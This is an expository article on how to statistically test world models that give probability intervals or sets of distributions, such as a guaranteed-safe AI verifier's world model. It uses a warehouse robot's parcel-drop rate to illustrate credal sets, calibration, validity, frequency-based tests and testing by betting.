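# Testing World Models That Output Probability Intervals or Sets of Distributions

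## What a set-valued world model claims, and what a test of it must do

A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its environment. Engineers use world models to predict outcomes before the system acts, usually as single probabilities, such as a 60 per cent chance of rain or a 15 per cent chance that a robot drops its load. Some models instead give a range of probabilities or a set of distributions. The methods for building and using these ranges and sets are called imprecise probability. In *Imprecise Probabilities*, a survey for people who validate computer simulations, the philosopher Bradley (2019) finds precedents in Keynes and Boole but dates the field's real start to the mid-twentieth century. Peter Walley's 1991 monograph was long the standard reference.

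Suppose a warehouse robot carries one parcel per run, and its world model puts the chance of a drop on each run between 0.10 and 0.20. The robot then drops 30 parcels in 100 runs. What those drops are evidence against, if anything, depends on what the interval means, which its endpoints alone do not specify.

In guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals in which a verifier proves that an AI system meets a safety specification, the proof holds only relative to a world model. Suppose the specification allows 250 expected dropped parcels in 1,000 runs. If the model gives an upper bound of 0.20 on the chance of a drop per run, the verifier can prove that the expected number is at most 200. If the real chance is 0.30, the expected number is 300, even though the proof contains no logical error. An interval from 0.10 to 0.40 would have covered the real chance, but the proof would then fail because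 the upper bound allows 400 expected drops. Whoever writes the model therefore has a motive to narrow the interval, and somebody else needs a way to check it. Bradley describes a similar problem in flood defences, where a planner builds for the moderate rise in sea level that climate models give on average, although their full range includes a large one.

### Credal sets and expectations

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, usually closed and convex, that a modeller offers in place of a single distribution. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a closed set contains its own boundary. For a yes-or-no event, a closed, convex credal set is an interval forecast, given by a lower and an upper probability. For more outcomes, *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) defines the lower probability of an event as the smallest probability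 that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability as the largest. The upper probability of an event equals one minus the lower probability of its opposite, so the lower probabilities of all events determine the upper ones, and vice versa.

The same idea extends from events to quantities such as cost or profit. The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value over the distributions in the set, and the upper expectation is the largest. Let a run end in one of three ways, with the parcel on time, late or dropped, and let the model put the chance of "dropped" between 0.10 and 0.20 and the chance of "late" between 0.10 and 0.30. "On time" takes whatever remains, so its chance lies between 0.50 and 0.80. The company earns 10 for a parcel on time and 4 for a late one, and loses 30 on a dropped one. Moving probability away from "on time" always hurts, so the worst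 distribution in the set has the other two at their upper limits, and the best has them at their lower limits:

- lower expectation: 0.50 × 10 + 0.30 × 4 − 0.20 × 30 = 0.2
- upper expectation: 0.80 × 10 + 0.10 × 4 − 0.10 × 30 = 5.4

The robot's expected profit is positive under every distribution in the set. If the loss on a dropped parcel rises to 35, the range becomes −0.8 to 4.9, so the set no longer settles whether to run the robot. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) bases its account of choice on this point: one option ranks above another only if it does so under every distribution in the credal set, and otherwise the agent is undecided.

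Lower probabilities do not add up the way ordinary probabilities do. In the example, "on time" has lower probability 0.50 and "late" has 0.10, yet "on time or late" has 0.80, because the probability of a drop is at most 0.20. Bradley points out that two different credal sets can share all their lower probabilities. A tester who checks only the bounds on individual events may therefore leave part of the model's claim untested. The lower expectations of all quantities, taken together, do uniquely determine a closed convex set.

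### Why a modeller would give a set

The simplest reason to output a set of distributions is a shortage of data. Singh and colleagues describe a weather forecaster with few observations and a coarse model who can honestly say only that the chance of rain is between 50 and 70 per cent. Picking the middle of that range, or spreading probability evenly over everything that might be true, would hide how little the forecaster knows. Chau and colleagues note that a single distribution cannot distinguish indifference from ignorance. For example, a coin that has landed heads in half of ten thousand tosses and a coin that nobody has ever tossed both get a probability of 0.5.

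A uniform distribution also implies claims the modeller never made. Bradley's example is a climate model with two inversely related quantities, the rate at which ice falls through clouds and the time it stays in them. If one has a uniform distribution, the other does not. Similarly, suppose a modeller knows only that two independent quantities each lie between 0 and 1, and gives both a uniform distribution. Their product then has about a 0.5% chance of exceeding 0.9. An engineer who ignores extreme values because of that figure is relying entirely on distributions chosen for convenience.

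Sources may also conflict, as when two weather stations or several experts disagree. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) starts from several training sets, each with its own data-generating distribution, and builds a credal set meant to contain the distribution behind the next one. One of its methods, epsilon-contamination, takes a fitted distribution L and includes every distribution of the form (1 − ε)L + εQ, where Q can be any distribution. If an engineer's fitted estimate is one drop in nine and ε is 0.1, the lowest chance of a drop in the set is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.10 and the highest is 0.10 + 0.1 = 0.20, which is the parcel interval.

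An interval can also arise because the modeller declines to assign a probability to some behaviour. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Suppose the robot drops a parcel one time in ten when the aisle is clear, and one time in five when a person steps into its path. Whether someone steps into its path depends on shift patterns, moods, and perhaps a worker who wants the robot to fail. If the modeller assigns no probability to that, the probability of a drop is again given as 0.10 to 0.20.

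Relying on a single distribution can be dangerous even when the model is nearly perfect. Bradley recounts an example by Frigg and colleagues in which a model of a chaotic system has an error over one time step that always stays below one in a thousand. About eight steps ahead, the model's predictions can all fall below 0.5 while the real system's values all lie above it, so anyone betting on the predicted distribution would be ruined.

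The width of an interval does not show which of these origins it has. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) makes the point that, in machine learning, two credal sets of equal diameter may need different remedies because one comes from a shift in the inputs and the other from ambiguous labels. In the warehouse, more runs would narrow an interval caused by limited data but would do little to narrow one caused by the worker in the aisle.

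### Three readings of "between 0.10 and 0.20"

On the *fixed* reading, every run has the same unknown chance of a drop, between 0.10 and 0.20. On the *moving* reading, the chance may change from run to run within the interval, and may even respond to earlier outcomes as an adversary would. On the *opinion* reading, the interval records a range of views; for example, one engineer says 0.10, another 0.14, and a third 0.20.

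Suppose the robot drops 50 parcels in its first 500 runs and 100 in the next 500. The overall frequency is 0.15, in the middle of the interval. On the fixed reading, the data are still very hard to explain, because even at the best-fitting chance, 0.15, a gap of 50 drops between the two halves is more than four standard deviations from zero. On the moving reading, they are easy to explain, since the chance may have been 0.10 at first and 0.20 later. The frequency need not converge in the long run, as long as it does not end up outside the interval.

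The moving reading still rules out many possibilities. Suppose every fifth run has a 0.35 chance of a drop and the rest have a 0.10 chance. The average is again 0.15, but the chance on every fifth run lies outside the interval. A tester who selects those runs in advance will detect this, but one who counts only the total number of drops will not.

The readings also differ on whether a frequency between the allowed values counts against the model. Suppose a model allows only two values, 0.10 and 0.20. If the chance is fixed, a frequency that stays near 0.15 over many thousands of runs refutes the model. If the chance may move between runs, the same frequency is consistent with the model, because a mixture of the two values produces it. Replacing the two values with their convex hull, the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.20, can therefore change what the data can refute.

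If the interval reports the spread of the three engineers' opinions, no number of dropped parcels can show that they did not hold those opinions, though any or all of them may turn out to be wrong. The range becomes a claim about the robot only when somebody adds that one of the engineers is right or that the truth lies between their views. Bradley discusses a version of this interpretation using James Joyce's metaphor of a "credal committee", in which an agent definitely believes only what every member of the committee accepts. He also discusses interpreting the range as limits on willingness to bet, as the robustness of a result when one varies the assumptions, or as the degree to which evidence supports a claim, and he does not treat these interpretations as exclusive. Of these, only the betting interpretation lets data test an opinion directly. *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (de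 Cooman and De Bock, 2021), for example, treats the ends of the interval as prices at which the forecaster must trade.

Even a large amount of data would not, in general, reveal whether an interval is a real feature of the process or a blurred picture of a precise probability that changes. Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman (2022), in *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models*, call an infinite sequence random for a model when no betting strategy of a specified kind succeeds against it. They prove that every constant interval wider than a point has exactly the same random sequences as some precise but changing forecast, though no algorithm can compute that forecast. The equivalence fails if forecasts must be computable, since de Cooman and De Bock show that some sequences are random for a constant interval but not for any more precise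 computable forecast. The interval may therefore be the best description available to a practical modeller, even one who believes the underlying probability is precise.

### Validity, calibration and sharpness

The usual standard for a forecaster who gives single numbers is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines forecasts for a finite list of events as calibrated if they add up to the number of events that occur. A forecaster who says 0.15 before each of 100 runs is calibrated if the robot drops 15 parcels. Meteorologists usually also require the sums to agree within each group of equal forecasts, so that it rains on 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 0.3.

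Höltgen uses an umbrella to show why this is useful. Carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 1 and lacking it on a wet day is a loss of 3, so one should take it whenever the forecast probability of rain exceeds 0.25. If the forecasts are calibrated group by group, that threshold gives the lowest actual total loss of any threshold. A forecaster who repeats the yearly average every morning is also calibrated, but hardly helps anyone decide. A good forecast must therefore also be sharp, which for single numbers means distinguishing wet days from dry ones. A set is sharper when it is narrower, which makes it more informative but also more likely to be wrong.

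The natural standard for a credal set is validity, meaning that the set contains the true distribution. In *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) require this for every input separately, so for each kind of parcel and each state of the floor. We can't check validity directly, because we observe only whether a run ends in a drop, not how probable a drop was. Many repetitions under identical conditions would help, but Jürgens and colleagues point out that in ordinary machine learning each input comes with a single outcome. Likewise, the robot never carries quite the same parcel over quite the same floor twice.

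Calibration is a weaker substitute for validity in the sense of Jürgens and colleagues, because validity implies calibration but not the other way round. Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, call a set of classifiers calibrated if some weighted average of its members is calibrated. Höltgen's simpler condition for interval forecasts is that the number of events must lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A model can be calibrated but not valid if, for example, it gives every parcel a 0.10 to 0.20 chance of falling when half are heavy and fall with chance 0.30, and the other half are light and never fall. The constant forecast 0.15 lies in the set and matches the overall frequency, but neither kind of parcel has a true chance inside the interval. A customer who ships only heavy parcels would see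 about 30% of them fall, which is more than the model's upper limit of 20%.

Höltgen would object to the phrase "true chance". He holds that every probability comes from a method of prediction, which includes a choice of what to notice, and that we should be wary of talking about a true distribution outside casinos and other tightly controlled settings. The parcels illustrate his concern. Sorting them by weight gives chances of 0.30 and 0, but sorting them by both weight and the robot's battery level gives other numbers. If he is right, validity is more a claim relative to a description than a hidden fact, and a modeller should state the description along with the interval. The objection doesn't apply to calibration on a named group of runs, which concerns only forecasts and counts.

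On either view, a tester can treat validity as a hypothesis. She first fixes the reading, then works out which data would be improbable under *every* distribution it allows, and rejects the set only if she sees such data. A set is therefore harder to reject than any one of its members. She also needs a limit on how often the test rejects a valid set, and some assurance that it will reject an invalid one, since a test that never rejects anything would meet the limit.

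A model can produce the same result by giving the vacuous forecast, which is the interval from 0 to 1 or the set of all distributions. This forecast always contains the true distribution, so it passes every test of validity. Höltgen notes that it also meets the interval condition for calibration. Widening a forecast by a smaller amount also helps. In *The Smallest Probability Interval a Sequence Is Random for* (2021), any sequence that is random for one forecast remains random for every less precise forecast, so widening never turns a pass into a failure. Mortier and colleagues therefore ask that the set contain the truth and be as small as possible.

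A set of distributions can owe much of its validity to its width. In a small example, Caprio and colleagues combine four training sets over three outcomes into upper probabilities of 0.5, 1 and 0.75, and find it quite plausible that the next distribution lies in the resulting set. That is plausible, but the set allows the second outcome any probability from 0 to 1. A wide interval can still be informative. De Cooman and De Bock prove that for any constant interval except the vacuous one (0 to 1), the sequences that are random for it form a meagre set, meaning they are topologically negligible among all sequences. This holds even for the interval from 0.01 to 0.99. The important distinction for them is between vacuous and non-vacuous forecasts, not between intervals and single numbers.

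Evidence may not narrow a forecast that starts out vacuous. Bradley describes a coin of unknown bias and a set of prior distributions that allows heads any probability from 0 to 1. After eight heads in ten tosses, the range is still everything strictly between 0 and 1, because some priors in the set are so concentrated that ten tosses barely change them. He thinks such extreme sets are unlikely in the validation of simulations. Learning can also widen a range. Suppose a fair coin is tossed together with the unknown one, and we are told only that they landed the same way up. The probability that the fair coin shows heads was exactly one half, but it now ranges from 0 to 1, because the announcement favours heads if the other coin favours heads and tails if it favours tails. Some philosophers count this as a defect of the method. Bradley argues that someone checking a simulation should want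 to see the wide range, because nobody knows how the two coins bear on each other.

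## Comparing interval forecasts with observed frequencies

The easiest way to check interval forecasts is to count the events and see whether the total lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. The warehouse robot's model gives a probability of 0.10 to 0.20 that the robot will drop its parcel on each of 100 runs, so the sums are 10 and 20. The robot dropped 30 parcels, so the model fails this check.

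Höltgen calls forecasts that meet this condition imprecisely calibrated, and he connects the condition to a user's gains and losses. Suppose the company earns 10 for each parcel that arrives and loses 30 for each one that falls. If between 10 and 20 parcels fall in 100 runs, the company earns between 200 and 600 in total, and a cautious owner can plan for 200. When payoffs differ between events, the condition must hold separately within each group of events with the same payoff. If a few of the parcels contain glass and cost 500 when they fall, a count over all the parcels puts no useful limit on the loss.

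The count does not allow for luck. If the chance of a drop is 0.20 on every run, the model is valid, but the robot will still drop 21 or more parcels in 100 runs about 44 per cent of the time. For single-number forecasts, Höltgen suggests widening each one by a small amount ε, which can shrink as the list of events grows. A tester needs to calculate how much to allow for luck.

### Allowing for luck

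If the runs are independent and all have the same chance of a drop, the number of drops follows a binomial distribution. The probability of 30 or more drops in 100 runs is then about 0.011 at a chance of 0.20, about 0.0001 at 0.15, and about one in 40 million at 0.10. The tester needs only the probability at 0.20 to judge the whole interval, because such a high count is even less probable at every lower value the interval allows. With 30 drops, the tester can therefore reject the model at the customary 5 per cent level, but not quite at 1 per cent.

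At the 5 per cent level, she should reject the model if she sees 28 drops or more, which has probability 0.034 when the chance is 0.20. A similar calculation at 0.10 gives a lower cutoff of 4 drops or fewer. The model passes with anything from 5 to 27 drops, a much wider range than 10 to 20, so bad models can pass too. If the real chance were 0.30, she would reject the model in a trial of 100 runs about 70 per cent of the time, and at 0.25 only about 28 per cent of the time. With 1,000 runs, the figure for 0.25 rises to about 98 per cent.

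The bound calculated for a constant chance also holds on the moving reading, where the chance may change from run to run within the interval. Suppose that before each run a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the robot drops its parcel if the number is below its chance for that run. A second, imaginary robot drops its parcel if the same number is below 0.20. Since the real robot's chance never exceeds 0.20, the imaginary robot drops a parcel every time the real one does. The real robot can therefore reach 30 drops only if the imaginary one does, so the probability that it reaches 30 is at most 0.011. In statistical terms, the imaginary robot's count stochastically dominates the real robot's.

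The argument holds even if an adversary sets each chance after watching all the earlier runs, because the next random number doesn't depend on them. But it requires the chance to stay at or below 0.20 *given everything that has happened so far*. Suppose that on one morning in five, at random, a technician fits the gripper wrongly and the robot drops everything all day. As of the evening before, each run has a 0.20 chance of a drop, but on one day in five there will be 100 drops in 100 runs. If the model is supposed to forecast each run using the results of the previous ones, it is wrong as soon as the first few parcels have fallen, and the tester is right to reject it. If it is only meant to forecast from the evening before, it is valid, and the binomial test would reject it far too often.

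The tester must also fix the number of runs in advance. If she checks the count after every run and stops when it looks bad, she will reject valid models more than 5 per cent of the time. Sequential tests are designed to avoid this problem.

### Errors that cancel out

A model can pass the count test and still be wrong about every case. Suppose a weather forecaster gives rain a probability of 0 to 0.1 on each of 50 days, and it rains on all of them. On another 50 days she gives it a probability of 0.9 to 1, and all of them stay dry. The lower probabilities add up to 45 and the upper ones to 55. She passes because the number of wet days, 50, is midway between these sums.

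Höltgen assigns a loss of 1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day and a loss of 3 to lacking one on a wet day. With these losses, someone who follows the forecasts leaves the umbrella at home for the first 50 days, carries it for the other 50, and expects to lose at most 20 in total but actually loses 200. Carrying the umbrella every day would have led to a loss of 50.

The usual remedy is to apply the count separately to each group of days with the same forecast. For the days with a forecast of 0 to 0.1, the lower and upper bounds sum to 0 and 5, but 50 days were wet, so the forecaster fails. She also fails on the other group, where at least 45 of the 50 days should have been wet.

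Grouping by forecast can't help when the forecasts are all the same. The model that gave both heavy and light parcels a chance of 0.10 to 0.20 will usually pass the test on a mixed load, so the tester has to group by something other than the forecast, in this case weight. Höltgen's reasoning suggests that the groups should depend on which decisions people will base on the forecasts and what is at stake for them. Somebody who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 0.25 needs calibration on only two groups of days, those with forecasts above 0.25 and those with forecasts below it. Grouping by equal forecast is useful to the public because it covers every such threshold at once.

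Testing heavy parcels separately leaves fewer runs for the test. If 50 of 100 parcels are heavy and 15 of those fall, the frequency is 30 per cent, just as it was in the original 100 runs. But at a chance of 0.20 per run, the probability of 15 or more drops in 50 runs is 0.061, compared with 0.011 for 30 or more in 100, so the tester can no longer reject the model at the 5 per cent level.

Testing several groups of runs also raises the risk of rejecting a valid model. For one group of 50 runs, the tester would reject the model at 16 or more drops, which has probability 0.031 if the true chance of a drop is 0.20, the model's upper limit. If she applied that rule to ten such groups, a valid model at its upper limit would fail in at least one of them about 27 per cent of the time. To keep the overall risk below 5 per cent, she has to require at least 19 drops in a single group, a frequency of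 38 per cent compared with the model's limit of 20.

Höltgen uses Hoeffding's inequality to show the same drawback without referring to true probabilities. Suppose a method's single-number forecasts are off by 0.2 on average over a large population of events. The error would look smaller than 0.05 in at most 0.4 per cent of possible samples of 500, and in at most about 10.5 per cent of samples of 200. Splitting the 500 into ten groups of 50 raises the bound to 57 per cent for each group, which is hardly a limit at all. These are upper bounds, so the real shares will be lower, but the error is clearly easier to miss in a smaller sample. The inference also assumes that the sample resembles a random draw from the population.

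Testing interval forecasts takes more data than testing single-number forecasts, because there are more possible intervals. A daily forecaster who rounds to tenths has 11 possible forecasts, so she gives each one on about 33 days a year on average. If she gives intervals whose ends are two different tenths, she has 55 possible forecasts and gives each one on fewer than 7 days on average. In practice a tester would have to pool similar intervals.

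The tester also cannot keep dividing the runs into smaller groups. With one run per group, the observed frequency of drops is either 0 or 1, so an interval from 0.10 to 0.20 always fails. Höltgen makes the related point that only perfect yes-or-no predictions would be calibrated well enough to compare every possible combination of choices over a list of events. The tester must also choose her groups before she sees the outcomes. Otherwise she could put all the dropped parcels in one group and reject any model whose upper probability is below 1.

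### Calibration for rules that update sets

Grouping by forecast also appears in a more theoretical definition of calibration, which concerns how an agent should revise a credal set after learning something. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2011) start with an agent's set of joint distributions over a signal and an outcome. An update rule takes this set and the observed signal and returns a new set. In the warehouse, the signal might be the color of the robot's warning light, red or green, and the outcome whether the parcel falls.

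Grünwald and Halpern group together all the signals after which the rule gives the same forecast for the outcome. For each group, they work out which chances of a drop the starting set allows, given that the signal belongs to the group. They call the rule calibrated if its forecast is always exactly that set of chances. This definition compares the forecasts with the agent's own starting set, not with data, so a calibrated rule protects her only if that set contained the truth.

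An earlier conference version from 2008, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, used a weaker definition of calibration, which required only that the forecast *contain* the allowed chances. Under that definition, a rule that returns the set of all distributions for every signal is calibrated, even though it discards everything the agent knew. The rule always makes the same forecast, so all the signals fall into one group, and the forecast includes every possible chance of a drop in that group.

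Requiring equality blocks this trick only when the starting set rules out some chances of the outcome. Suppose the agent knows that the light turns red exactly when the robot is about to drop its parcel, but has no idea how often that happens. A rule that ignores the light returns every chance of a drop from 0 to 1. Since her starting set allows all of these chances, the rule is calibrated even in the stricter sense. Conditioning on the light is also calibrated, and it lets her know for certain whether the parcel will fall.

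Grünwald and Halpern therefore also require a rule to be *sharply* calibrated, meaning that it is calibrated and no other calibrated rule is strictly narrower. One rule is strictly narrower than another if its set of distributions is always contained in the other's and is sometimes smaller. In the example, ignoring the light fails this requirement because conditioning on the light is narrower.

Conditioning isn't always the sharper rule. Suppose instead that the agent knows the overall chance of a drop is exactly 0.15 but doesn't know how it relates to the light. If she conditions on the colour, her forecast becomes 0 to 1 whether the light is red or green. Both colours then belong to the same group, where the chance of a drop is still 0.15, so conditioning is not calibrated in the strict sense. Ignoring the light keeps her forecast at 0.15 and is sharply calibrated. In general, if the starting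 set is convex, every sharply calibrated rule sorts the signals into groups and conditions on the group, though the groups may depend on the set.

Ordinary conditioning, which treats each signal as its own group, is sharply calibrated if the starting set is convex and *rectangular*. In a rectangular set, any allowed probabilities for the signals can be combined with any allowed forecasts after each signal. A model that puts the chance of a drop anywhere between 0.10 and 0.20 after red, and separately between 0.10 and 0.20 after green, meets both conditions if it places no limits on the frequency of red.

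Convexity matters here because a mixture of 0.10 and 0.20 can again produce 0.15. Suppose the model allows only those two values after each colour, both colours are equally common, and the real chance is 0.10 after green and 0.20 after red. The forecast is the same and correct on every run, but the chance over all the runs is 0.15, which the model doesn't allow. The conference version claimed that conditioning is calibrated for every set. The later version, which corrects a significant error in the treatment of calibration, uses a similar example to show that the claim fails without convexity.

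### When frequencies do not settle

If the frequency of drops settles at 0.15, it seems that a forecaster could replace the interval with the number 0.15 and match the observed count just as well. What data, then, would support a set over a single number? *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability* (Walley and Fine, 1982) gives the oldest worked-out answer. Its models treat the interval as a property of the experiment itself, not a result of anyone's ignorance. Repetitions of the experiment are alike and unlinked, yet the models favour relative frequencies that remain unstable.

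In a made-up example of this behavior, the robot's chance of a drop is 0.20 up to run 1,000, 0.10 up to run 10,000, 0.20 up to run 100,000, and so on, with each stretch ending at ten times the run number of the last. The frequency over all runs so far falls to about 0.11 by run 10,000, climbs to about 0.19 by run 100,000, and keeps swinging between roughly those values. If the chance switched every 500 runs instead, the swings would shrink and the frequency would settle at 0.15. Both schedules keep the chance within the interval from 0.10 to 0.20, but only under the first do the changes still show in the overall frequency after many runs.

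Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, use such traces to define imprecise probability. They start from an infinite sequence of outcomes, without assuming an underlying probability, and collect the cluster points of the relative frequencies, which are the values that the running frequency comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. For the swinging robot, these are all the values between about 0.11 and 0.19. If the frequency converges, the only cluster point is the ordinary probability. The construction gives upper probabilities that obey the usual rules for credal sets. Conversely, when there are finitely many possible outcomes, they can construct a sequence whose cluster points form a set chosen beforehand. We can therefore interpret someone whose opinion is a credal set as reasoning about such a sequence.

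Walley and Fine estimate the lower end of the interval by ignoring an early part of the record and taking the lowest running frequency in the rest. The highest running frequency gives the upper end. According to *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026), the ignored part must grow without limit as the record grows, and the estimate succeeds in the long run, in a sense defined through lower probabilities. For the swinging robot, the running frequencies from run 10,000 to run 1,000,000 give an interval of 0.11 to 0.19. Luck can't explain so wide a range, because with a constant chance of 0.15 the running frequency after 10,000 runs has a standard deviation below 0.004. But a robot that carries 100 parcels a day would need 27 years to produce a record this long.

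The estimate can also miss the interval. When the chance switches every 500 runs, the running frequency converges and the estimate shrinks to the single value 0.15, even though the chance keeps alternating between its two extremes. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, prove a negative result about this estimator, which they consider less troubling than it first appears. They note that imprecision can also appear as subsequences whose frequencies differ from the overall one. They credit this line of work to Fine and colleagues, especially a 2009 paper by Fierens, Rego and Fine. If the robot's chance of a drop is 0.20 by day and 0.10 by night, with equal numbers of day and night runs, the overall frequency settles at 0.15, while the day and night frequencies settle at 0.20 and 0.10.

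That second kind of evidence again raises the problem of choosing groups. Richard von Mises, who founded the frequency theory of probability in 1919, required that frequencies converge and that they stay the same in every subsequence picked out by a *selection rule*. Except in trivial cases, no sequence can satisfy this for all possible rules, since one of them picks out exactly the runs that end in a drop. Von Mises therefore defined randomness relative to a set of rules suited to the problem. A set of probabilities derived from subsequences must also be tied to a set of rules, because its width depends on which subsequences the tester examined, so a tester who never separates day from night will find no interval.

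Work on real data has been modest. In 2001, Fierens and Fine used Kolmogorov complexity (roughly the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence) to simulate typical sequences from a set of distributions. They then took first steps towards inferring such a set from data, and tried this on the vowels in internet messages. *Learning Convex Sets of Probability from Data* builds on Walley and Fine and expresses optimism that observable features of a sequence can reveal that it came from a convex set of distributions. Fröhlich and Williamson mention climate records in which frequencies fail to stabilise, and with Derr they cite long series of measurements that behave the same way. They also quote Ivanenko and Labkovsky, who thought that statistical regularity breaks down once people act deliberately. A worker who sometimes wants the robot to fail would be an example.

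No finite record can prove that a frequency will never settle. Fröhlich and colleagues accept this, and treat convergence and divergence as idealisations of records that look stable or unstable. A long record can make a single fixed probability untenable, but it can't show whether the chance at each moment was a set of probabilities or, as with the swinging robot, a precise probability that changed over time. Persiau and colleagues found the same ambiguity even in infinite sequences.

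None of this evidence is relevant to an interval that a modeller gave only because she had too little data. If she said that a fixed probability lay between 0.10 and 0.20, and the frequency settles at 0.14, her forecast was right, and it makes sense for her to narrow the interval.

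## Betting against an interval forecast

A tester who counts drops has to fix the number of runs in advance, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in her total. She can avoid both problems by betting against the forecasts run by run and treating her winnings as evidence against them. The idea goes back to the French mathematician Jean Ville in the 1930s, and Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk have since built a theory of probability on it.

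Their game has three players: a Forecaster, a Sceptic who bets against his forecasts, and Reality, who settles the outcomes. De Cooman, Persiau and De Bock (2023), in *Randomness and Imprecision*, set out the version for intervals. Imagine a ticket that pays 1 if the robot drops its parcel on the next run and nothing otherwise. The lower end of the interval is the highest price at which the Forecaster will buy this ticket, and the upper end is the lowest price at which he will sell it. Each round then has four steps:

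1. The Forecaster announces an interval for the next run, such as 0.10 to 0.20. He may change it from one round to the next.
2. The Sceptic buys tickets from him at 0.20, sells him tickets at 0.10, or does nothing. She may trade fractions of a ticket, but only as many as she could pay for whatever happens.
3. The robot makes its run, and both players see whether the parcel fell.
4. They settle up, and the Sceptic takes her new capital into the next round.

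The Sceptic starts with a capital of 1 and never borrows. A tester can play this role on paper, without real money, using only the forecasts and the outcomes.

### Why winnings count as evidence

Suppose the chance of a drop on the next run is p. The Sceptic gains p − 0.20 on average from a ticket bought at 0.20, and 0.10 − p from a ticket sold at 0.10. If p lies between 0.10 and 0.20, neither amount is positive, so no combination of trades can have a positive expected gain. In credal-set terms, the upper expectation of her gain is at most zero. De Cooman and colleagues also show the converse, that the Forecaster has to accept every bet with this property. Checking whether a bet is allowed therefore only requires computing its expected gain at the two ends of the interval.

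If the model is valid, the Sceptic's expected capital after the next run is therefore never more than her current capital, whatever has happened so far. Mathematicians call a process with this property a supermartingale, and a *test* supermartingale if it also starts at 1 and never falls below 0. The argument doesn't require the runs to be independent or the chance to stay the same, so it covers the moving reading, even if an adversary sets the chances.

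By Ville's inequality, if the model is valid, the probability that the Sceptic's capital *ever* reaches C is at most 1/C. To see why for C = 20, suppose she quits as soon as she has at least 20. Her expected capital is still at most 1. If she reaches 20 with probability π, her expected capital is at least 20π, because she has at least 20 in those cases and at least 0 otherwise. So π is at most 1/20.

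A tester who rejects the model when the capital reaches 20 will thus reject a valid model at most 5 per cent of the time. This limit holds no matter when she stops, so she can look at the account after every run, stop when she likes, or carry on for another year because the result looks promising.

### The parcels again

Suppose the Sceptic spends an eighth of her capital on tickets before every run. With a capital of 1, she buys 0.625 of a ticket at a price of 0.20. If the parcel falls, she has 1 − 0.125 + 0.625 = 1.5, and if it doesn't, she has 0.875. Each drop therefore multiplies her capital by 1.5, and each safe run by 0.875.

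If the chance of a drop is 0.20, the bet is fair, because 0.20 × 1.5 + 0.80 × 0.875 = 1. If the chance is 0.15, each bet leaves her with about 97 per cent of her capital on average, and if it is 0.10, about 94 per cent. The two multipliers are also likelihood ratios, because a drop is 1.5 times as probable at a chance of 0.30 as at 0.20, and a safe run is 0.875 times as probable. If the real chance is 0.30, this bet makes her capital grow fastest in the long run.

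After 30 drops in 100 runs, she has 1.5³⁰ × 0.875⁷⁰, or about 16.7. That is less than 20, so she can't yet reject the model. If the robot keeps dropping parcels at the same rate, she passes 20 after about 107 runs and has about 280 after 200 runs, with 60 drops.

The order of the drops doesn't affect her final capital, but it can affect whether she rejects the model. If 25 of the 30 drops came in the first 60 runs, her capital was about 236 by then and she had already rejected the model. That rejection stands even though her capital later fell to 16.7, because Ville's inequality applies to the highest capital she reaches.

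### The price of stopping at any time

With 30 drops in 100 runs, the binomial test for a fixed number of runs gave a probability of 0.011 and rejected the model at the 5 per cent level. The bettor's capital of 16.7 corresponds to a bound of 1/16.7, or 0.06. She needs 31 drops to have a capital of 20 at the end of 100 runs, while 28 are enough for the binomial test to reject the model. If the real chance is 0.30, the binomial test rejects the model about 70 per cent of the time, and the bettor reaches 20 within 100 runs only about 60 per cent of the time. But she can continue betting after that, and because her capital grows in the long run at a chance of 0.30, she is certain to reject the model eventually.

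The loss comes from the Sceptic keeping her options open, not from betting itself. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, recall a theorem of Ville's that turns any fixed test into a betting strategy. If an event has probability α, some strategy multiplies the Sceptic's capital by 1/α whenever the event happens. Before each run, her capital equals the probability of the event given the results so far, divided by α.

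Suppose the Sceptic bets that the robot will drop at least 28 parcels in 100 runs, which has probability 0.034 if the chance of a drop is 0.20. Another drop always makes this event more likely, so she only ever buys tickets, and the Forecaster has to sell them to her at 0.20. She ends with about 29 if there are 28 or more drops, and with nothing if there are fewer. If she instead spends an eighth of her capital on tickets in each run, she has only 5.7 after 28 drops, but she still has 3.3 after 27 and can go on playing.

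Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas design a strategy that avoids most of the loss when the tester knows when she will stop. The Sceptic bets a larger share of her capital when she is far from her target and when few runs remain. They use this strategy to build confidence intervals for an unknown mean, and prove that for independent, identically distributed data the width approaches that of the usual large-sample interval as the sample grows. Earlier betting methods gave wider intervals even in the limit.

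### Choosing the stakes

A stake suited to a drop probability of 0.30 works badly when the model's error is smaller. The Sceptic's capital shrinks in the long run if the robot drops fewer than about 24.8 per cent of its parcels. After 22 drops in 100 runs, her capital would be 0.22, even though a drop probability of 0.22 lies outside the interval. Low capital is therefore not evidence that the model is valid, because she may have made the wrong bet.

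If drops occur at a steady rate of 25 per cent, her capital takes about 2,460 runs to reach 20 with her original stake. Half that stake, a sixteenth of her capital, is the best one for this rate and takes about 406 runs. If she does not know the rate in advance, she can hedge by splitting her money equally between two accounts at the start and using one of the stakes in each. Their total is still a test supermartingale, and it reaches 20 in about 500 runs.

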